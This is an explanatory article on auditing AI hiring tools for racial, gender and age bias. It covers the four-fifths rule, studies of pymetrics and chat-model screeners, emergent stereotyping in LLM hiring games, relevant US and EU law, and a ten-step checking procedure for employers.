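The pymetrics hiring algorithm judged applicants by their results in 12 or 16 online games designed to measure traits such as planning and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a program to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees from those of random people in its database. The program gave each applicant a score between 0 and 1 and recommended those who scored above 0.5, about 58 per cent of applicants on average. The tool wasn't a chat model, so the results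 aren't evidence of how one would treat a CV, but the measurement problems they reveal could affect any screening tool.

#### The four-fifths rule

The researchers used the standard that American regulators apply to hiring. It compares each group's selection rate with that of the most successful group:

impact ratio = group's selection rate ÷ highest group's selection rate

A ratio below 0.8 (four fifths) is a sign of "adverse impact" if the difference is also statistically significant. To check significance, let s₁ and s₂ be the two selection rates, n₁ and n₂ the numbers of applicants, and p the selection rate of the two groups combined:

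z = (s₁ − s₂) ÷ √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

The difference counts as significant if z is at least 1.96 in either direction.

The result can depend on whether the tester combines different jobs. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for each of two jobs:

| | Group X advanced | Group Y advanced | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job A | 80% | 40% | 0.5 |
| Job B | 40% | 80% | 0.5 |
| Both jobs combined | 60% | 60% | 1.0 |

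Each job fails the rule badly (z is 5.8 in size), but the two gaps cancel out in the combined figures.

Combining results across jobs can also produce a false alarm. Suppose a system advances 80 per cent of applicants from each group for one job and 40 per cent from each group for another. If 90 of the 100 applicants from group X apply for the first job and 90 of the 100 from group Y apply for the second, the combined rates are 76 and 44 per cent. The impact ratio is 0.58, even though both groups advance at the same rate within each job.

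#### What the combined figures hid

Across all positions, pymetrics recommended 58.3 per cent of white, 56.8 per cent of Hispanic, 53.3 per cent of Asian and 52.5 per cent of Black applicants. The lowest impact ratio was 0.90, so the tool seemed to comply with the rule. The company's own researchers had already published a similar result.

When Bommasani and colleagues examined each position separately, they found adverse impact against Black applicants in 10.6 per cent of the positions with enough data, and against Asian applicants in 5.3 per cent. These positions received 26 per cent of all applications from Black people and 15 per cent of those from Asian people. In Stanford HAI's summary of the study, *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, the researchers describe these figures as shares of applicants, but the paper gives them as shares of applications. The shares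 of Black and Asian applicants who applied to at least one such position were higher, at 31 and 19 per cent. If the tool had recommended Black and Asian applicants for these positions as often as it recommended the most successful group, about 41,000 more of their applications would have advanced.

These figures include a correction for testing hundreds of positions. Without it, the shares of positions with adverse impact rise to 17.6 per cent for Black applicants and 8.5 per cent for Asian applicants. Regulators might reasonably use the uncorrected result when they investigate a single employer.

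About 60 per cent of applicants didn't state their race, and the researchers left out positions where fewer than 30 applicants did. They think this made them underestimate the total harm. They probably did undercount the applications affected, but the percentages could be too high or too low, because applicants who state their race may differ from those who don't.

Adverse impact also doesn't prove unequal treatment, as the earlier licence example showed. The researchers had no independent measure of who would have done the job well. Stanford HAI's claim that such tools "increase racial bias" goes further than the evidence, because the study didn't compare the tool with the same employers' earlier screening methods.

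### Rejected by every employer

If many employers use the same tool, one bad score can keep an applicant out of several jobs. Of the people who applied to four positions through pymetrics, 10 per cent were not recommended for any of them. If the decisions had been independent, with the average rejection rate of 42 per cent, only about 3 per cent would have been rejected all four times. This rough estimate ignores differences between positions, but the researchers' own baseline, which accounts for them, was also below the actual rate.

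This is partly because pymetrics stored each person's game results and reused them for 330 days. It also used 42 of its scoring models for more than one company, so an applicant could get exactly the same score from two employers.

Bommasani and colleagues contrast this with Kline and colleagues' field experiment, in which rejections by different companies were close to independent. The comparison probably exaggerates the effect of sharing a tool, because Kline and colleagues made their fictional applicants about equally appealing. Real applicants differ in ability, so some would be rejected repeatedly even if every employer used a different method.

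The researchers also ran 939 real applicants through 495 of the company's models, and every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52 of them. But people don't apply for every job, so a simulation limited each person to positions that shared applicants with the ones they had chosen. Applicants then needed 25 applications to bring the risk of getting no recommendation below 0.1 per cent, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

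#### Would chat models reject the same people?

Different employers might reject the same candidates even if they chose models from different companies. Bone and colleagues had ten open models choose between two invented candidates for jobs in 76 occupations. They counted a candidate as excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose that person less than half the time. The base models excluded 5.6 per cent of candidates and the post-trained models excluded 17.3 per cent.

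Most of the increase came from closer agreement unrelated to demographics, probably because the post-trained models gave more weight to qualifications. An employer would want some of that agreement. But exclusion also varied between groups, mainly by age and less by race and gender. The post-trained models excluded 20.1 per cent of candidates over 45 and 14.5 per cent of those under 35.

An employer that tests only its own system can't tell whether other employers reject the same applicants. A vendor with many clients could count the people its tool never recommends. Bone and colleagues suggest that regulators run standard audits to compare firms' biases.

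### Testing with real requests

A developer can make its tests more realistic by using real user requests. At OpenAI in 2024, Eloundou and colleagues used 1.1 million ChatGPT prompts, which a language model had sorted into 66 common tasks. They replayed each prompt with different first names stored as the user's name. GPT-4o then compared pairs of answers without being shown which name had produced which. It assessed whether giving one answer to a woman and the other to a man would reflect a harmful stereotype, and in which direction.

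Random variation can make two answers look stereotyped. If ChatGPT suggested teaching projects half the time and engineering projects half the time to everyone, a quarter of the pairs would match the stereotype and a quarter would reverse it. The researchers therefore subtracted one rate from the other:

net stereotype rate = stereotyped pairs − reversed pairs, as shares of all pairs

In this example the net rate is zero. In a random sample of real chats, the net gender rate was below 0.1 per cent for all six models tested. Story writing had the highest rate, above 2 per cent for GPT-3.5 Turbo and below 1 per cent for the newer models. The researchers found no significant differences by race or gender in the quality of GPT-4o mini's answers.

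The results for race are less reliable than those for gender. GPT-4o's ratings of gender stereotypes agreed closely with people's ratings (a correlation of 0.86). For race, the correlations were 0.75 for comparisons between Asian and white users, 0.67 for Black and white users, and only 0.34 for Hispanic and white users. Ratings by models from other companies didn't agree with people much better overall.

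The method also tests only fairness to the user, not to people the user asks about. A low rate means that ChatGPT treats Ashley and Anthony similarly when they ask for help, but doesn't show how it would rank their CVs for an employer. At the time, OpenAI's rules prohibited some high-stakes automated decisions about people, but users could still ask for them. Outsiders can't repeat the study because the chats are private, but Eloundou and colleagues published instructions for running the same test on other prompts. An employer could use the approach on its own past requests by changing the applicant's name instead of the user's.

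#### What system cards report

Developers publish system cards, which describe a model's abilities and its safety tests. In its June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that the models respond to prompts about bias and integrity much as its earlier models did. The bias section of another Anthropic card covers political even-handedness, election integrity and the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering. That benchmark tests whether a model relies on stereotypes when it answers questions about people from different groups, such as which of two men uses drugs.

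These are useful checks on a general-purpose model, but none of them measures how it scores CVs or essays. A model can do well on such questions and still make biased associations, as Bai and colleagues found with GPT-4. A good benchmark score is therefore not evidence that a model will screen applicants fairly.

### Stereotypes learned on the job

A system can also become biased after launch if it learns from the results of its own decisions. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, using a game that psychologists had already used on people. A model acted as a hiring consultant for an imaginary city. In each of 40 rounds, it chose between applicants from four invented groups, the Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki, for a job such as doctor or janitor, then learned whether the hire had succeeded. Every hire had a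 90 per cent chance of success, whatever the group or job.

The jobs fell into four classes. To measure how far a model confined each group to particular classes, the researchers used the entropy of the group's hires. If p₁ to p₄ are the shares of a group's hires in the four classes, then

entropy = −Σ pⱼ log₂ pⱼ

stratification = 2 − average entropy of the four groups

The score is 0 if every group's hires are spread evenly across job classes and 2 if each group gets only one class. Random hiring scored 0.25, since 40 hires rarely come out perfectly even. People scored 0.84, the newest models averaged 1.39, and OpenAI's o3 scored 1.83. Within each model family, newer and larger models separated the groups more.

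The models mostly gave the groups different jobs each time they played, so early luck explains the pattern better than the sound of the invented names does. But when Claude Sonnet 4 answered without reasoning first, its choices were more consistent between games, which suggests that the names or the order of the options also influenced it.

The models may have given groups different jobs without rating any group as worse at them, because a model loses nothing by repeating a successful choice when nearly every hire succeeds. The effect on a Weki who wants to be a doctor is the same whatever the reason. Wu and colleagues tested this explanation by lowering everyone's chance of success to 10 per cent, and the models generally spread the jobs more evenly. But when GPT-4o was given more realistic rates, between 6 and 87 per cent depending on the job, it still scored 0.82, or 0.60 when it reasoned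 first.

Telling the models to be fair helped only sometimes. A bonus for hiring people from groups that had rarely held that kind of job worked much better and brought most models below the score for random hiring. But the bonus makes a person's group part of the decision, so it replaces one form of unequal treatment with another.

Real applications contain far more information than a group label. In a related task about resettling refugees, adding each person's age and education reduced the separation between groups, though not equally for every model. The game also gave the models a record of earlier results. A screener that handles each application in a fresh conversation can't learn a stereotype from such a record, but an assistant that remembers past hires could. A paired test before launch wouldn't catch this bias, because it wouldn't exist yet.

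### What the law requires

In the United States, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits employment discrimination, and the four-fifths rule comes from federal guidance on enforcing it. Title VII doesn't require employers to test a system before launch, but adverse impact can be enough to start an investigation. The guidance applies the rule to each job separately, so Bommasani and colleagues did the same. A low impact ratio isn't automatically illegal, since the employer may have a good business reason for the requirement that caused it.

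In 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which challenges the principle that a neutral practice can be unlawful because of its unequal effects. An executive order can't repeal Title VII, so applicants can still sue, but federal agencies may bring fewer cases of this kind.

The most important lawsuit so far is against Workday, whose screening software most large American companies use. According to *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, a federal judge in California ruled in June 2026 that Workday must face class-action claims that its software discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers. The ruling doesn't decide whether the claims are true, but it shows that companies that supply screening software can face such claims, as well as the employers that use it. *AI Tends to Develop New Stereotypes to Base Hiring Decisions On* (Yildirim, 2026) describes another suit, in which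 Meta employees claim that the company based layoffs on an AI system biased against people with disabilities and people who had taken protected leave.

New York City's Local Law 144, in effect since July 2023, requires an independent auditor to calculate impact ratios for automated hiring tools. But the city's guidance lets a vendor supply data from several employers, and its worked example appears to combine all the data. An audit done this way could miss the gaps in jobs A and B above. Bommasani and colleagues cite research showing that the law has had limited effect, partly because employers can decide for themselves whether it covers them.

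The European Union's AI Act classes systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates as high-risk. Providers will have to carry out a conformity assessment to show that these systems meet the Act's requirements, and monitor them in use. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026).

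Of these laws, only New York's currently requires a bias test, and that test compares selection rates. None specifically requires a paired test, so an employer could comply with all of them without finding out whether a name changes its system's decisions.

### A checking procedure

The steps below are for an employer. A school could follow them by replacing positions with assignments and selection rates with average marks.

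1. Record the model's version, the full prompt, the information the model receives and what happens to people who score badly. A test result applies only to that combination.

2. Before launch, run paired tests on that exact system, using requests that staff have actually written. Test each main kind of job separately, since opposite gaps can cancel out, and use enough pairs to detect the smallest gap that would matter.

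3. If there is a gap, try a remedy such as removing names, then test again with the cues that remain, in case the remedy removed only part of the bias or reversed it.

4. Run the system on real applications for a few months while people still make the decisions. This can reveal a requirement that excludes many more people from one group, which a paired test would miss.

5. Ask applicants to state their race and gender voluntarily, and store the answers where the model can't read them. Without this information, nobody can calculate selection rates after launch.

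6. Calculate impact ratios for each position, along with the number of applicants. If 30 people from each of two groups apply, and 60 per cent of one group and 40 per cent of the other get through, the ratio is only 0.67 but z is 1.55, so chance could explain the gap. In that case, it is better to wait for more applicants to the same position than to add in data from different ones.

7. When a position has a low ratio, run a paired test on its real applications. If changing the names consistently changes the decisions, stop using the model for that position until the problem is fixed. If not, find the requirement that causes the gap and check whether the job really needs it.

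8. Regularly give a random sample of rejected applications to a recruiter who doesn't know what the system decided. Otherwise the employer will rarely discover that it is turning away good people.

9. Keep the results of past hires out of the model's prompt and memory. If the system needs them, repeat the paired tests as the record grows, since early luck could teach it a stereotype.

10. Repeat the paired tests whenever the vendor updates the model or someone rewrites the prompt or job description. Agree before launch which results would suspend the system and who has the authority to do it, because stopping will be harder once recruiters depend on it.
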